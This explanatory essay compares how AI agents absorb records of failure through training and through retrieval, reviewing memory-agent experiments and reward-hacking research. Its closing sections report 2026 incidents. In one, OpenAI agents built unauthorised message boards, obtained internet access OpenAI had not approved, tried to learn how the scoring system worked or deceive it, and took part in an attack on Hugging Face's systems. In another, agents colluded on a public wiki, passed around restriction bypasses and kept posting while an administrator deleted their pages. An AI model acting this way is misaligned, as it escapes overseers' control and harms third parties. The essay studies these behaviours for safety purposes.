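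Both versions of the model could still recite the charter, and both gave similar answers when asked whether they preferred rules to profit. A model can therefore recite a rule and endorse it in conversation without acting on it. A developer who gets a correct answer from a model about the pharmacy incident has learned little about how it would handle a spending limit. Documents seem to matter more when later training does not settle how the model should behave. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models with identical later training could adopt different values, depending on the documents they had been trained on beforehand.

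In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) delivered the same message through the context and through the weights. They studied reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score by exploiting the test instead of doing the task. They trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 103 coding problems with faulty tests and rewarded it for passing those tests. Models that learned to cheat also behaved worse elsewhere, for instance in a scenario where a trading assistant could frame a colleague. Telling the models in the context during training that cheating was acceptable in this case prevented the wider bad behaviour, although they still cheated.

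Jose and Stastny then trained the model on about 56,000 invented documents that contained the message and presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. The model described reward hacking favourably afterwards, even when challenged. But once it had learned to cheat on the coding problems, it behaved worse than models not trained on the documents, with misalignment scores of 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36. The comparison used four or five runs of each kind.

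One of the invented documents retells a real case from 2016, in which an agent in a boat-racing game drove in circles to collect points and never finished the race. Models trained on the documents learned to cheat faster, and in nearly every run they were cheating within 10 to 15 steps. Jose and Stastny attribute this to both the knowledge of the tricks and the documents' approving tone. An incident report may describe the same tricks but seldom has an approving tone, and the experiment does not separate the effects of knowledge and tone. The experiment also used the context only to influence training, so it does not show what an agent that has finished training would do with a report it retrieved.

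### The two routes compared

| | Training | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Months, until a developer releases a newly trained model | Until a search index includes the page, often much sooner |
| Need to search | None | The agent has to decide to search and choose suitable words |
| Precision of detail | Often only the gist, and better for widely reported cases | The exact text, or the passages that the tool returns |
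| Effect on disposition | Can be broad and hard to predict | Possible while the text is in the context |
| Persistence | Every session with that model | One session, unless the agent saves a note |
| Reversibility | Takes further training, which may only suppress the knowledge | The operator can delete notes, but copies may remain |
| Visibility | Hard to trace to a source | Queries and page addresses, if the operator logs them |

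A model's training data can be many months out of date. *HiFi-RAG* (2025) reports that in November 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the newer Gemini 3.0 all had a training cutoff of January 2025. Gemini 3.0 therefore had nothing in its weights about the previous ten months, and the gap grows as people keep using a model. With the same ten-month gap, a model whose training data ended just after the pharmacy published its account in April would come out the following February.

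A search index can include a new page from a busy news site within hours, but a little-visited company page may take weeks, and some pages are never indexed. An agent that already has a page's address can fetch it without waiting for indexing. So retrieval is usually the only way for an agent to learn about recent failures.

A retrieved record also makes it easier to tell where an agent's knowledge came from. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) notes that a model stores knowledge implicitly in its weights, which makes the source hard to trace and updates expensive. Training's effects on conduct are even harder to trace. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, observe that developers often cannot tell from reading training data whether it will make a model misaligned, and currently find out by auditing the model afterwards. Their forecasting method, in which a language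 model reads the data and rates how strongly it pushes towards misbehaviour, performed well above chance.

Fine-tuning on examples that look harmless can also cause misalignment. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models on examples that were all appropriate in their own setting, then tested the models in a setting where the same behaviour was wrong. On gender equality, the rate of misaligned answers rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1%. A developer therefore can't rule out a bad effect by reading every incident report in the training data and finding nothing objectionable. With retrieval, an observer can at least see that the agent opened a report, although the log may not show what the agent took from it.

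The routes also differ in how easily a developer can undo them. An operator can quickly delete a note from an agent's memory, but removing knowledge from a model's weights is harder and may not last. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking quickly stopped working after they fine-tuned the protected models on ordinary Wikipedia text, even though the fine-tuning wasn't meant to restore the suppressed biology knowledge. The filtered models still lacked that knowledge after the same fine-tuning, which suggests that leaving text out of the training data is more reliable than suppressing the knowledge later. Filtering is possible only before training, and whether developers should filter out incident reports is a separate policy question.

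If an agent saves a note about a record it retrieved and reads the note in every later session, retrieval affects that agent more like training does. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that copies of one released system diverge as they meet different users and save different information, while developers mostly test the single version they release. Such tests would show what all the copies know from training but would miss what an individual copy has read and saved since release. Retrieval and training can also overlap, for example when agents use a shared message board during training.

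### How often an agent would use a record

Retrieval has several steps, and an agent can fail at each of them. The chance that an agent uses a particular record in one run, meaning one attempt at a task, is:

P(use) = P(search) × P(find given search) × P(apply given find)

P(search) is the chance that the agent looks for records of earlier failures. P(find given search) is the chance that the search returns the record and the agent reads it. P(apply given find) is the chance that reading the record changes what the agent does. The formula applies both to a cautious agent and to one acting against its instructions, though the values would probably differ.

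The experiments give some idea of the last two values, but only for answering questions. O'Brien and colleagues supplied the passage, so the models didn't have to find it. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the software searched every time and the models had to find and apply the facts. If the models guessed at random whenever this failed, retrieval gave them a usable answer for 54% to 67% of the questions. An agent would probably do worse with incident reports, because an exam question has a definite answer, while a report about another company's system may not fit the agent's task. None of these studies measured how often an agent chooses to look for records of failure.

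Suppose, with invented values, that an agent searches in 2% of runs, that half of its searches find the record, and that it applies the record 30% of the time after reading it. Then P(use) is 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.003, or three runs in every thousand. A test of 100 independent runs would probably miss this behaviour, since the chance of seeing it at least once is about 26%. Over 1,000 runs, that chance rises to 1 − 0.997^1,000, or about 95%.

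The runs may not be independent, even without shared memory. Copies of one model with the same task tend to write similar queries, and the same search engine then returns similar results. In an extreme case, there is a 50% chance that every search finds the record and a 50% chance that none does. The average is still three uses in 1,000 runs, but the chance of at least one use falls to about 50%.

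Knowledge from training is correlated in the same way, since all copies of a model have the same weights. Suppose there is a 0.3% chance that a model has learned a usable version of the record in training, and that if it has, it uses the record in every run. The average use per run is again 0.003. But there is only a 0.3% chance that the model uses the record at all in 1,000 runs, and if it does, it uses it in all of them.

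When agents share memory, their runs are no longer independent, and they use the record far more often because one agent that finds it can spare the others the search. In the original example, each run has a 1% chance of finding the record (0.02 × 0.5). Suppose the runs take place one after another, the first agent to find the record always saves a note about it, and every later agent reads the note. On average, the first find comes at run 100. After that, P(search) and P(find given search) no longer matter, and each run has a 30% chance of using the record. The expected number of uses in 1,000 runs rises from 3 to about 270.

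Those assumptions favour sharing. A short note may leave out the detail that made the record useful, so a reader would be less likely to apply it. Agents that all start at the same moment cannot benefit from a note that one of them writes at the end. Some agents may also never open the right file, but if only one later run in ten reads the note and the others search as before, the expected number of uses is still about 30. A developer who tested each agent with an empty memory would measure 0.3% and could underestimate the rate in actual use by a factor of ten or more. An operator who notices the note can return later runs to the original rate by deleting it, provided that no agent has copied it elsewhere.

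## Experiments with agents that keep and reread records of failure

Since 2023, researchers have built agents that write notes about their own failures and reread them during later tasks. These experiments test more of the retrieval process than question-answering tests do, because the agent has to act on what it reads. The notes usually raise the agent's average score, by widely varying amounts, but they also make it fail some tasks it could do without them.

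### Attempt, lesson and recall

An agent attempts a task and gets a signal about the outcome, which may be just pass or fail. A language model, often the agent's own, reads the log of the attempt and writes a short lesson. Software stores the lesson and adds it to the agent's context during a later attempt. The model's weights don't change, so any improvement comes from the text.

*Reflexion* (2023) described an early version of this loop. After each attempt, the model wrote a summary of what had gone wrong, and the agent had that summary in its context when it tried again. On ALFWorld, a simulated home where the agent types commands to do chores, the agent outperformed strong baselines by 22 percentage points after 12 rounds. The gains were 20% on HotPotQA, a set of questions that each require several facts, and up to 11% on HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems.

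A Reflexion agent can retry the task it failed, whereas in Yudkowsky's argument a system gets only one critical try. The agent in *ExpeL* (2023) comes closer to that situation because it learned on one set of tasks and then worked on others. It wrote down insights from its training tasks and did better than two standard kinds of agent that had none. *ExpeL* also found that insights from one group of tasks could help with a different target task. All the insights fit into the agent's context, but an agent that kept learning indefinitely might need a retrieval step to choose among them.

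*ReasoningBank* (2025) draws general strategies from an agent's successes and failures. It also has the agent make several attempts at a task, so the model that writes the lessons can compare attempts that went differently. The combination improved performance and reduced redundant exploration.

### What failures add to successes

In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested what an agent would lose by keeping and copying only its successes. They had an agent work through practice tasks without memory, and a model then wrote up to three insights about each run, stating what to do and when. They ran the comparison on PlanCraft, which sets crafting problems from the game Minecraft, and ScienceWorld, which simulates simple science experiments. Insights from failed runs alone gave higher scores than insights from successful runs alone, and insights from both gave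 the highest.

Insights from failures also caused the most regression, which Lee and colleagues measured as how often an agent with memory fails tasks that it solves without memory. With insights from failed runs alone, regression reached 9.3% on PlanCraft and 9.4% on ScienceWorld. The outcome label covers the whole run, so the model has to guess which of many actions caused the failure. A wrong guess can make the agent avoid a step that it needs, whereas a wrong guess about why a run succeeded may do little harm, since repeating the whole sequence can still work.

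*Causal Episodic Memory for Feedback-Driven Agent Repair* (Vo, Chu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much smaller benefit from failures. Its agent, MERIT, translates questions about a database into SQL queries. The underlying model's first answer was right for 58.90% of the 1,034 questions in the Spider collection and 38.40% of the 1,534 in the BIRD collection. After a wrong answer, the agent had up to seven more tries, and the test software indicated after each one whether it had succeeded.

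When a repair worked, MERIT stored the last wrong query with its correction. When all seven tries failed, it stored the last unsuccessful change. On later questions, it could retrieve up to three corrections and one unsuccessful change. MERIT reached 69.79% on Spider and 48.44% on BIRD, compared with 66.34% and 47.35% for an agent that had the same seven tries but no memory of earlier questions. The gain on BIRD was barely distinguishable from chance.

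Removing the unsuccessful changes from MERIT's memory lowered accuracy by 0.13 percentage points on Spider and 0.09 on BIRD. Each drop is about one question, and smaller than the variation from reordering the questions. MERIT could still learn from failures, because every stored correction includes the wrong query it replaced. The experiment suggests that records of failures with no known fix add little once the agent has examples of failures that were fixed.

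### Wrong lessons and how they survive

To find out how memory makes agents fail, Lee and colleagues collected 355 failed runs on tasks that the agent had solved in all three attempts without memory. The runs came from five memory systems, including ExpeL and ReasoningBank. A second model compared each failed run with a run without memory and traced 184 of the failures (52%) to a remembered item that the agent had followed. The item was wrong in 70 cases and valid but irrelevant to the task in 41. The agent misused the item in 45 cases, and in 28 it followed the item although memory held a better one. The second model found no link to memory in the other 171 failures, some of which probably happened by chance, since agents vary from run to run.

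In one case, ExpeL's memory contained a rule that a task involving a lamp was finished once the object lay beside the lit lamp, even though the run that had produced the rule contradicted it. The agent followed the rule and failed a task it could solve without memory.

Lee and colleagues' remedy, WikiTrace, links each insight to a summary of the run behind it and to the complete log of that run. The agent starts with all the insights in its context. It is instructed to open the linked files when an insight lacks a detail, conflicts with another insight or comes from a failed run. Across eight sets of test tasks, the agent averaged 79.5 without memory, 87.0 with the insights alone and 90.2 with both insights and links. Adding the links increased the cost of each task by 17%.

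Regression averaged 6.5% with the insights alone and 4.5% with the links. Rerunning the agent without memory gave 9.7%, so a task that the agent passes once without memory but fails with it is weak evidence that the memory did harm. In 43% of the runs where the agent opened a linked record, it changed its plan because of what it found. In one PlanCraft task, an insight from a failed run wrongly ruled out a procedure that another insight recommended. The agent with links checked the successful run, saw that the procedure worked and completed the task. The agent with only the insights followed the mistaken insight and failed.

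A wrong lesson can also return after it has been deleted. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe a cycle they call error reproduction. Suppose the pharmacy's ordering agent wrongly concludes that every supplier needs two signatures, saves this as a rule and follows it for a month. Its logs now show it asking for two signatures on every order. If somebody deletes the rule, a model that later reads the logs for lessons may infer the same rule again. An operator trying to remove the error would have to deal with the logs too.

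Wang and colleagues compared four kinds of memory over ten rounds of learning, using three models in three simulated environments. The percentages are success rates on test tasks, averaged across the nine combinations of model and environment.

| What the agent keeps | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.6% |
| Rules inferred from past runs | 49.0% |
| Both rules and full logs | 49.3% |
| Full logs of past runs | 53.5% |
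| Full logs, with guidance written for each task and then discarded | 59.9% |

Agents did better on average with every kind of memory than with none, despite the paper's title, but memory did harm in particular cases. On ALFWorld, Llama-4-Scout succeeded in 54.7% of tasks when the software discarded its guidance after each task. When the software kept the guidance for reuse, the rate fell to 26.7%, slightly below the model's 29.3% with no memory. The same change lowered the ALFWorld success rate of a stronger model, Qwen3-Coder-Next, by only 3.3 percentage points.

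These comparisons show that stored rules can hurt performance, but they don't establish that errors pass from one rule to the rules derived from it. To look for this pattern, Wang and colleagues flagged a rule if success was at least five percentage points lower on the test tasks where the agent retrieved it than on the others. In most of the six settings, rules derived from flagged rules were more likely to be flagged, and the largest gap was 55 percentage points. However, a rule might be flagged only because agents retrieve it for hard tasks, and the rules derived from it would then be flagged for the same reason. Wang and colleagues describe the evidence as observational and do not claim that it shows causation.

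Screening rules helped in one of their tests but not in another. When GPT-5.5 checked new rules before the software stored them, the agent that relied on stored rules improved its success rate on WebShop, a simulated online shop, from 38.7% to 46.0%. Adding the approved rules to the agent that normally discards its guidance lowered its success rate from 56.0% to 44.0%. So even rules that had passed a check could interfere with guidance written for the task.

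### Lessons always in view and lessons fetched on demand

A correct lesson can also do harm if it is in an agent's context when it isn't needed. In *Sentry*, Ji, Lu and colleagues (2026) give the example of advice to broaden a search when repeated queries return nothing relevant. The advice helps an agent that is stuck, but an agent that is doing well has to decide at every step whether it applies. In one WebShop run, an agent with three such rules in its context found a product that matched the request but kept comparing alternatives and never bought anything.

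Sentry is software that runs beside the agent and keeps the lessons out of its context until something goes wrong. At each step, it checks the proposed action and the last five rounds of reasoning, action and result. If the action is invalid, Sentry asks the agent for a valid one. If the agent is repeating itself, making no progress or relying on claims that its observations don't support, Sentry retrieves up to five lessons about that kind of failure. It then reviews the next ten rounds and saves a new lesson only if the agent has recovered.

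Ji and colleagues built a set of lessons from 50 tasks and tested it on 50 others with Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model. WebShop gives a reward of up to 1 for buying the right product. Mind2Web Replay uses recorded visits to real websites and measures how much of each recorded task the agent completes.

| Set-up | WebShop | Mind2Web Replay |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 0.186 | 0.421 |
| Sentry without stored lessons | 0.251 | 0.533 |
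| Lessons fetched when Sentry detects a failure | 0.364 | 0.651 |
| The same, with all the lessons also in the context throughout | 0.296 | 0.599 |
| Lessons fetched on failure, with new ones added during the test | 0.495 | 0.729 |

Keeping the lessons in the agent's context at all times cancelled about 60% of their benefit on WebShop and 44% on Mind2Web Replay, though the agent still did better than without stored lessons. ACE, an earlier system, keeps a growing playbook of advice in the agent's context. When Ji and colleagues removed the lessons about failure from that playbook, ACE's score rose from 0.335 to 0.391 on WebShop and from 0.562 to 0.643 on Mind2Web Replay.

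Sentry also worked better when its lessons matched the agent's failure. The WebShop score was 0.33 with lessons chosen at random, 0.43 with lessons about the same broad type of failure, and 0.50 with lessons that also shared a more specific label, such as looping or stopping too early. Advice at the wrong time could be worse than none. In a separate WebShop test, a version of Sentry that gave guidance at every scheduled check, whether or not the agent was failing, scored 0.136, compared with 0.170 for the agent alone.

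Ji and colleagues also tested whether the interventions caused the recoveries. They took 200 moments at which Sentry had intervened because of a lack of progress or faulty reasoning, and continued each run twice from that point, once with the intervention and once without. The agent recovered in 60.5% of the runs with the intervention and 33.5% of those without. The final score was higher with the intervention in 74 pairs, lower in 25 and tied in 101, so recovering from one problem often did not change the final score.

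Sentry uses the same model to do the task, detect failures and judge recoveries, which could make its judgments too generous. Two researchers on the team checked a sample and agreed with 86.0% of its decisions about whether to intervene and 81.8% of its judgments about recovery. The complete system also worked with a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, but Ji and colleagues tested permanent exposure only on the smaller model. A more capable model might be better at ignoring lessons that don't apply.

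### Why the results differ

Several of the 2026 studies retested the older methods with other models and tasks. The gains vary widely even for a single method.

| Method | Test | Without the method | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexion | Ji and colleagues, WebShop | 0.186 | 0.295 |
| Reflexion | Wang and colleagues, nine combinations | 40.6% | 52.9% |
| Reflexion (adapted) | Vo and colleagues, BIRD | 47.35% | 51.24% |
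| ExpeL | Wang and colleagues, nine combinations | 40.6% | 45.0% |
| ExpeL | Lee and colleagues, eight test sets | 79.5 | 80.3 |
| ReasoningBank | Ji and colleagues, WebShop | 0.186 | 0.250 |
| ReasoningBank | Lee and colleagues, eight test sets | 79.5 | 81.7 |

The results vary partly because some agents had less room to improve than others. Lee and colleagues' agent already solved about 94% of the ALFWorld tasks without memory, so no lesson could add much. The adapted Reflexion beat MERIT on BIRD by 2.80 percentage points, but it called the model nearly twice as often, and the extra reasoning may explain some of its lead.

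The records also differ in content. MERIT's negative records contain a failed attempt but no explanation of why it failed. Lee and colleagues' model wrote down plausible causes for each failed run, and Sentry keeps only failures the agent recovered from. Records of failure seem to be more useful when they include a cause or a remedy, although no study compared all three kinds on the same tasks.

The studies seem to conflict most over whether an agent should have all its lessons in its context at once. Lee and colleagues put every insight there from the start and the average rose by 7.5 points, whereas Ji and colleagues found that doing so cancelled much of the benefit. Sentry's lessons are mostly about the agent's own habits, such as looping or searching for too long, and apply only at certain moments. Many of Lee and colleagues' insights are probably about the environment, such as the correct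 format for a command, and stay true throughout the task. The agents in the two studies also used different models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and the small Qwen model.

Wang and colleagues may have found poor results for stored rules partly because their agents updated their memories over ten rounds, so a wrong rule could influence many later runs. Lee and colleagues built each memory once and then froze it, so errors made during the test could not be stored and repeated. Both studies still support keeping the full log, since Wang and colleagues' agents did better with logs than with rules, and Lee and colleagues' agent did best when it could check a rule against its log.

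Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Memory as Belief*, argue that a lesson has no fixed value. In their example, advice to solve a programming problem by recursion, in which a procedure calls itself, works well on small inputs but can fail on large ones when memory is limited. The lesson's past success rate would not reveal this if all the earlier problems had been small.

### Records written by somebody else

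In most of these experiments, the lessons came from the same model's runs in the same environment. An incident report usually concerns another organisation's system, and its author did not write it with a particular reader's task in mind. Studies of faults in cloud computing services come closer to the use of such reports, because human engineers had recorded the earlier incidents.

In *Recommending Root-Cause and Mitigation Steps for Cloud Incidents using Large Language Models*, Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2023) tested whether models could suggest causes and fixes to the engineers on call when a cloud service fails. Using more than 40,000 incidents at Microsoft, they compared GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models with and without fine-tuning. They scored the suggestions automatically, also asked engineers who had owned the incidents to judge them, and concluded that the approach was promising.

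*Automated Root Causing of Cloud Incidents using In-Context Learning with GPT-4* (2024) replaced fine-tuning with retrieval. The software found relevant past incidents and put them in GPT-4's context as examples, and GPT-4 then proposed a cause for the new incident. This method outperformed a fine-tuned GPT-3 by an average of 24.7% across the study's measures, which agrees with Yang and colleagues' finding that retrieval beat fine-tuning on plain text about news events. But GPT-4 is also much more capable than GPT-3, so the 24.7% reflects both the retrieved records and the better model.

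A company's own incident archive is also a much better source than the public record of AI failures. It holds tens of thousands of cases from one company's services, whereas Kumar and colleagues' registry holds a few hundred incidents spread over many products. The cloud models only proposed a diagnosis, and an engineer could reject a bad one before anybody acted on it.

Wang and colleagues ran a small test in which an agent acted on notes that another model had written. GPT-5.5 wrote pairs of reusable instructions, one correct and one containing a wrong rule. Qwen3-Coder-Next then attempted 30 tasks in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps. It solved 23% of them with no instructions, 40% with the correct ones and 20% with the wrong ones. An agent can therefore benefit from a record that it did not write. The agent solved about one fewer task with the wrong instructions than with none,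 which is too small a difference to show that they did any harm.

### From repeated tasks to rare incidents

The agents in these experiments practised on tasks much like those in the test. Lee and colleagues' results suggest that memory helps less as the resemblance weakens. On AppWorld tasks with familiar apps, WikiTrace raised the score from 75.4 to 89.5. On tasks that needed apps absent from the practice set, it raised the score only from 72.7 to 75.8, and both ExpeL and ReasoningBank scored lower than the agent without memory. The tasks with new apps were also harder on average, which may explain part of the difference. In Vo and colleagues' study, restricting MERIT to records from other databases lowered its score on BIRD by 2.74 percentage points, which erased its gain over the agent without memory.

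The hospital's agent has to apply lessons from the pharmacy across a larger difference in setting, and probably only the general advice would still be useful. An incident report could help by stating which conditions the failure depended on.

Practice tasks also give quick feedback, so researchers can remove bad lessons. Sentry checks within ten rounds whether its advice worked, and its WebShop score fell from 0.468 to 0.343 when Ji and colleagues let it store advice without that check. Xu and colleagues' system estimates how much each lesson contributes by rerunning the task without it. Nobody can rerun a major incident this way, but a developer could simulate it and test the lessons there.

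A lesson from a single incident also has very little evidence behind it. Xu and colleagues represent a lesson's chance of being useful with a beta distribution, which has two parameters, α for evidence that the lesson helps and β for evidence that it doesn't. The average of the distribution is α / (α + β). With no evidence, both parameters equal 1 and every probability is equally likely. Their system has a trained model estimate the parameters for each task, but simple counting illustrates the idea:

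- A lesson that has worked once in one try has α = 2 and β = 1, so its estimated chance of being useful is 67%, with a standard deviation of 24 percentage points.
- A lesson that has worked 97 times in 100 has α = 98 and β = 4, so the estimate is 96%, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points.

A plain success rate would rank the first lesson higher, at 100% compared with 97%. A rule drawn from one large failure has even less evidence behind it than the first lesson, because often nobody has tried the rule.

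Fetching a lesson after a failure has begun helps only if there is still time to recover. The pharmacy's agent overspent for nine days, so a lesson fetched on the second day would have prevented most of the loss. The agent on Replit deleted a live database, and a lesson fetched afterward would have been too late. An agent has to check such an action before taking it. AgentForesight, one of the systems that Ji and colleagues compared with Sentry, checks each action in advance but keeps no lessons from earlier failures. On WebShop it scored 0.168, about the same as the agent alone.

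In most of these experiments, software supplied the lessons automatically, so the results show little about whether an agent would look for a record on its own. WikiTrace comes closest to measuring this, because its agent chose whether to open the record of the earlier run that an insight came from. In the three simulated text environments, it did so in 22% of runs on easy tasks and 44% on hard ones. Its instructions encouraged it to look and the files were already available, so an agent without such prompting would probably search the web for old incident reports less often.

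The experiments provide the least evidence about agents that use records of failure to attempt something forbidden. The closest comparison is MERIT's record of a repair that never worked. That record shows one failed approach and no successful one, and it hardly helped. A detailed incident report contains more information, but it can go out of date because a company usually changes its defences after a real break-in, whereas a simulated shop stays the same after an agent fails in it.

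## What agents did with shared records in 2026

Researchers built the memories in those experiments and told the agents to use them. In two cases from 2026, agents with no permission to contact one another created their own shared memory, in one case on OpenAI's internal systems and in the other on a little-used public wiki. Agents in both cases also got past restrictions on what they could reach or write, and some in the OpenAI case then broke into Hugging Face's systems. The agents' messages show how quickly a record can pass from one agent to another and what agents do after reading it.

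### Notes in a package store

OpenAI's agents often need to install software while they work, so the company gave them access to an internal store of software packages. Many agents shared one login and could both read from the store and write to it. On 12 May an agent in a training run needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach. It reasoned that another agent might have the file and left a note in the store asking for a copy. Other agents found such notes on 13 May and began adding their own, according to OpenAI's technical report. By 26 May agents had obtained internet access that OpenAI had not approved, relying partly on information from the notes.

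The notes grew into a message board. Late on 4 July the agents' traffic made the store unavailable, and OpenAI took it offline on 5 July. A replacement without the old messages went into service on 6 July, and OpenAI resumed its tests of hacking ability the next day. On 8 July agents were again leaving messages for one another.

### The July board

The most detailed account of this second period is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research. They analysed a copy of the board and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released.

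OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a collection of hacking tasks, and intended each agent to work alone. Some of the tasks were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks in OpenAI's tests, 198 had never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198.

The main board began at about 23:00 UTC on 8 July, when an agent that had decided its task was impossible posted a request for ideas. Other agents had started a smaller board about five hours earlier, but the main board's founder didn't know about it. Three hours after the founder's request, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, not counting files. After six hours, 76 agents had posted 1,953. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had taken part and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. They were still a small minority of the agents OpenAI had launched.

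Wijk and colleagues also sorted the messages by content. Of the 63,363 that shared information, asked for something or reported a result, 59% shared information or ideas, 30% asked questions or made requests, and 11% reported results.

These counts are probably close to complete, because the investigators traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that had written them. Their account of what the agents were thinking is less certain, because they had too much text to read themselves and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident. It made errors that they sometimes took a while to notice, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

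### What agents gained from one another's notes

About ten hours after the main board began, a new agent arrived with the same task as the founder and a much larger budget. It asked for the founder's full notes, and the founder posted its findings in several parts. After reading them, the new agent concluded that it didn't need to inspect one component because the founder already had. It then sent hundreds of assignments to other agents. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work from the new agent, directly or through others.

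The founder was still running when it shared its notes, so the newcomer could ask it questions. A reader of an incident report can't usually do that, and neither can an agent that opens a memory file from a finished session.

Agents on the board also learned from failures. Early on 9 July, an agent reported that its working environment had crashed and restarted, and asked what could have caused this. Another agent volunteered to try to cause a restart and report back, but no report came. Over the next ten minutes, the others grew worried and posted warnings not to repeat the test, and agents became much more cautious about trying to cause restarts. This is a clear example of agents avoiding a failure because of a record of it, although the record contained only the volunteer's announcement and the others' guess about why it had not reported back.

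Agents also spread wrong lessons. One agent inferred a schedule from a few restarts and predicted the next one, but others soon showed that it was mistaken. A later agent made a similar forecast and persuaded several others to bring their plans forward, but no restart came at the predicted time. Other agents on the board could correct a mistake within hours if events soon exposed it, whereas in Wang and colleagues' experiments a bad rule could stay in an agent's memory through many rounds.

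A single discovery could redirect most of the agents on the board. On 11 July, after an agent posted a finding about Hugging Face's systems, the share of active agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to more than 90% within hours. All of these agents had already joined the board, so the figure doesn't show how an agent that hadn't joined would respond to finding such a message.

According to OpenAI, on 19 July agents running on a different internal model found and used material that earlier agents had left in the store. That model had not been involved in the Hugging Face break-in.

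### A check that OpenAI had apparently not implemented

According to the ExploitGym instructions, each agent had to use one particular weakness in a target program, and any other approach would fail. Within hours, agents on the board had found a way to produce the correct answers without doing the tasks. But they had read the ExploitGym research paper and concluded from it that the scoring system would check their transcripts and reject answers obtained in the wrong way.

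Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI had not implemented this check. The agents could have gotten full marks by submitting the answers they already had. Instead, hundreds of them spent days trying to learn how the scoring worked or to deceive it.

The founder shared research that saved the newcomer work, but it also passed on its mistaken belief that the answers couldn't be used because the scoring was too strict. The newcomer had little reason to doubt this belief, since it came from a published paper and the other agents shared it.

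This belief also contributed to the attack on Hugging Face. An automated analysis of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruitment found that 97 were interested in the scoring system and around 60 joined mainly to learn about it. The investigators had no time to check these classifications carefully.

A published description can be accurate about one version of a system and wrong about another. An incident report, for example, may describe safeguards that the environment of the agent reading it lacks. Relying on a wrong description can harm others as well as the agent. In this case, the agents missed an easy route to full marks, and Hugging Face suffered an attack that many of them might not have joined if they had known how OpenAI scored the test.

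### Training and retrieval in the rebuilt board

OpenAI removed the first board's messages, yet a new board appeared two days after the replacement store went into service. OpenAI reports that the agents that began it ran on a model trained while the first board existed. This suggests that training and retrieval may have acted together, in three steps:

1. During training, some agents found notes that others had left and used them in their own work. This was retrieval.
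2. When an agent that had used notes did well on its task, training adjusted the weights to make its whole course of action more likely. The model could become more inclined to leave notes and look for them, even if it didn't remember what any particular note contained.
3. In July a model with these weights met an empty store. One agent wrote a new note, and others found it through retrieval.

OpenAI's own review supports parts of this account. In some training runs, agents left notes in shared systems as memory or to test how a system worked. Agents that found these notes sometimes inferred that other agents were using the system and that they could collaborate there. OpenAI found that training had reinforced the use of improvised channels, and believes this probably made the idea of a message board more obvious to the agents in July.

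The first board may not have caused the second. The agent that left the note on 12 May thought of it before the store had a message board, and an agent in July could have had the same idea on its own. OpenAI believes the habit grew out of training with its official collaboration tool, which could explain both boards.

The agent that founded the main July board also noticed that many other agents were using the same store, and it posted its request about seven hours after discovering that it could write there. It seems more likely to have worked out the idea than to have repeated a familiar habit.

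Agents built on the same model can also invent the same thing separately. On 9 July one agent created a personal mailbox on the board, but nobody used it. About five hours later another agent set up a mailbox, and Wijk and colleagues believe it hadn't copied the first. A third agent later looked at an existing mailbox and explicitly decided to follow the convention. An observer who saw only the finished mailboxes could not have told which agent had copied the idea and which had come up with it independently.

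In one training run that contributed to the research model, OpenAI found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not meant to share, rose sharply. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, because that was outside the scope they had agreed with OpenAI.

An experiment could separate the explanations. Researchers would train two copies of a model identically, except that one could not find other agents' notes during training. They would then give many agents from each copy an empty shared store and count how often a board appeared. If both copies started boards equally often, the first board would probably not explain the second. Repeating the test with a few notes already in the store would show how much retrieval adds.

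### The DSE wiki

The second case began at almost the same time on the public web. DSE wiki is a 25-year-old German-language site for programmers that hardly anybody still edited. Four researchers, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen, discovered that AI agents had been using it as a message board. They published their findings on collusion.wiki, where they count about 18,000 posts across several public sites, including about 17,000 edits on DSE wiki. The agents used more than 3,700 names they had chosen themselves.

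The agents worked on timed research tasks that usually had five questions. In one example, an agent had almost 16 minutes for the first question and then a break of about 43 minutes, during which it could search but didn't know the next question. For later questions, an agent might have only 65 seconds. Many agents received questions that others had already answered, so a posted answer could save another agent nearly all the work, and advance notice of a question was almost as valuable.

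Agents first posted on DSE wiki on 24 May, leaving lists of useful links. On 16 June they started writing to one another in large numbers, and they made about 13,000 edits over the next seven days. The posts stopped abruptly on 22 June, apart from a few on 1 and 2 July.

One agent posted a method for getting around a restriction, and 14 minutes later another agent wrote that it had used the method successfully. *AI Agenti od OpenAI řádili na německé wiki*, a Czech news report from Centrum.cz, dates the first post to 20 June. The exchange suggests that a note can change what another agent does much faster than a person could write an incident report. But the second agent's success is only its own claim, and the public posts don't show what it did.

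The notes were hard to get rid of. At the peak, the wiki's administrator deleted about 100 pages a day while the agents created about 400, according to Gulf News' *AI agents found an abandoned corner of the internet*. Agents also made backup copies. The researchers reconstructed most of the deleted pages from the wiki's history, which records all but the shortest edits.

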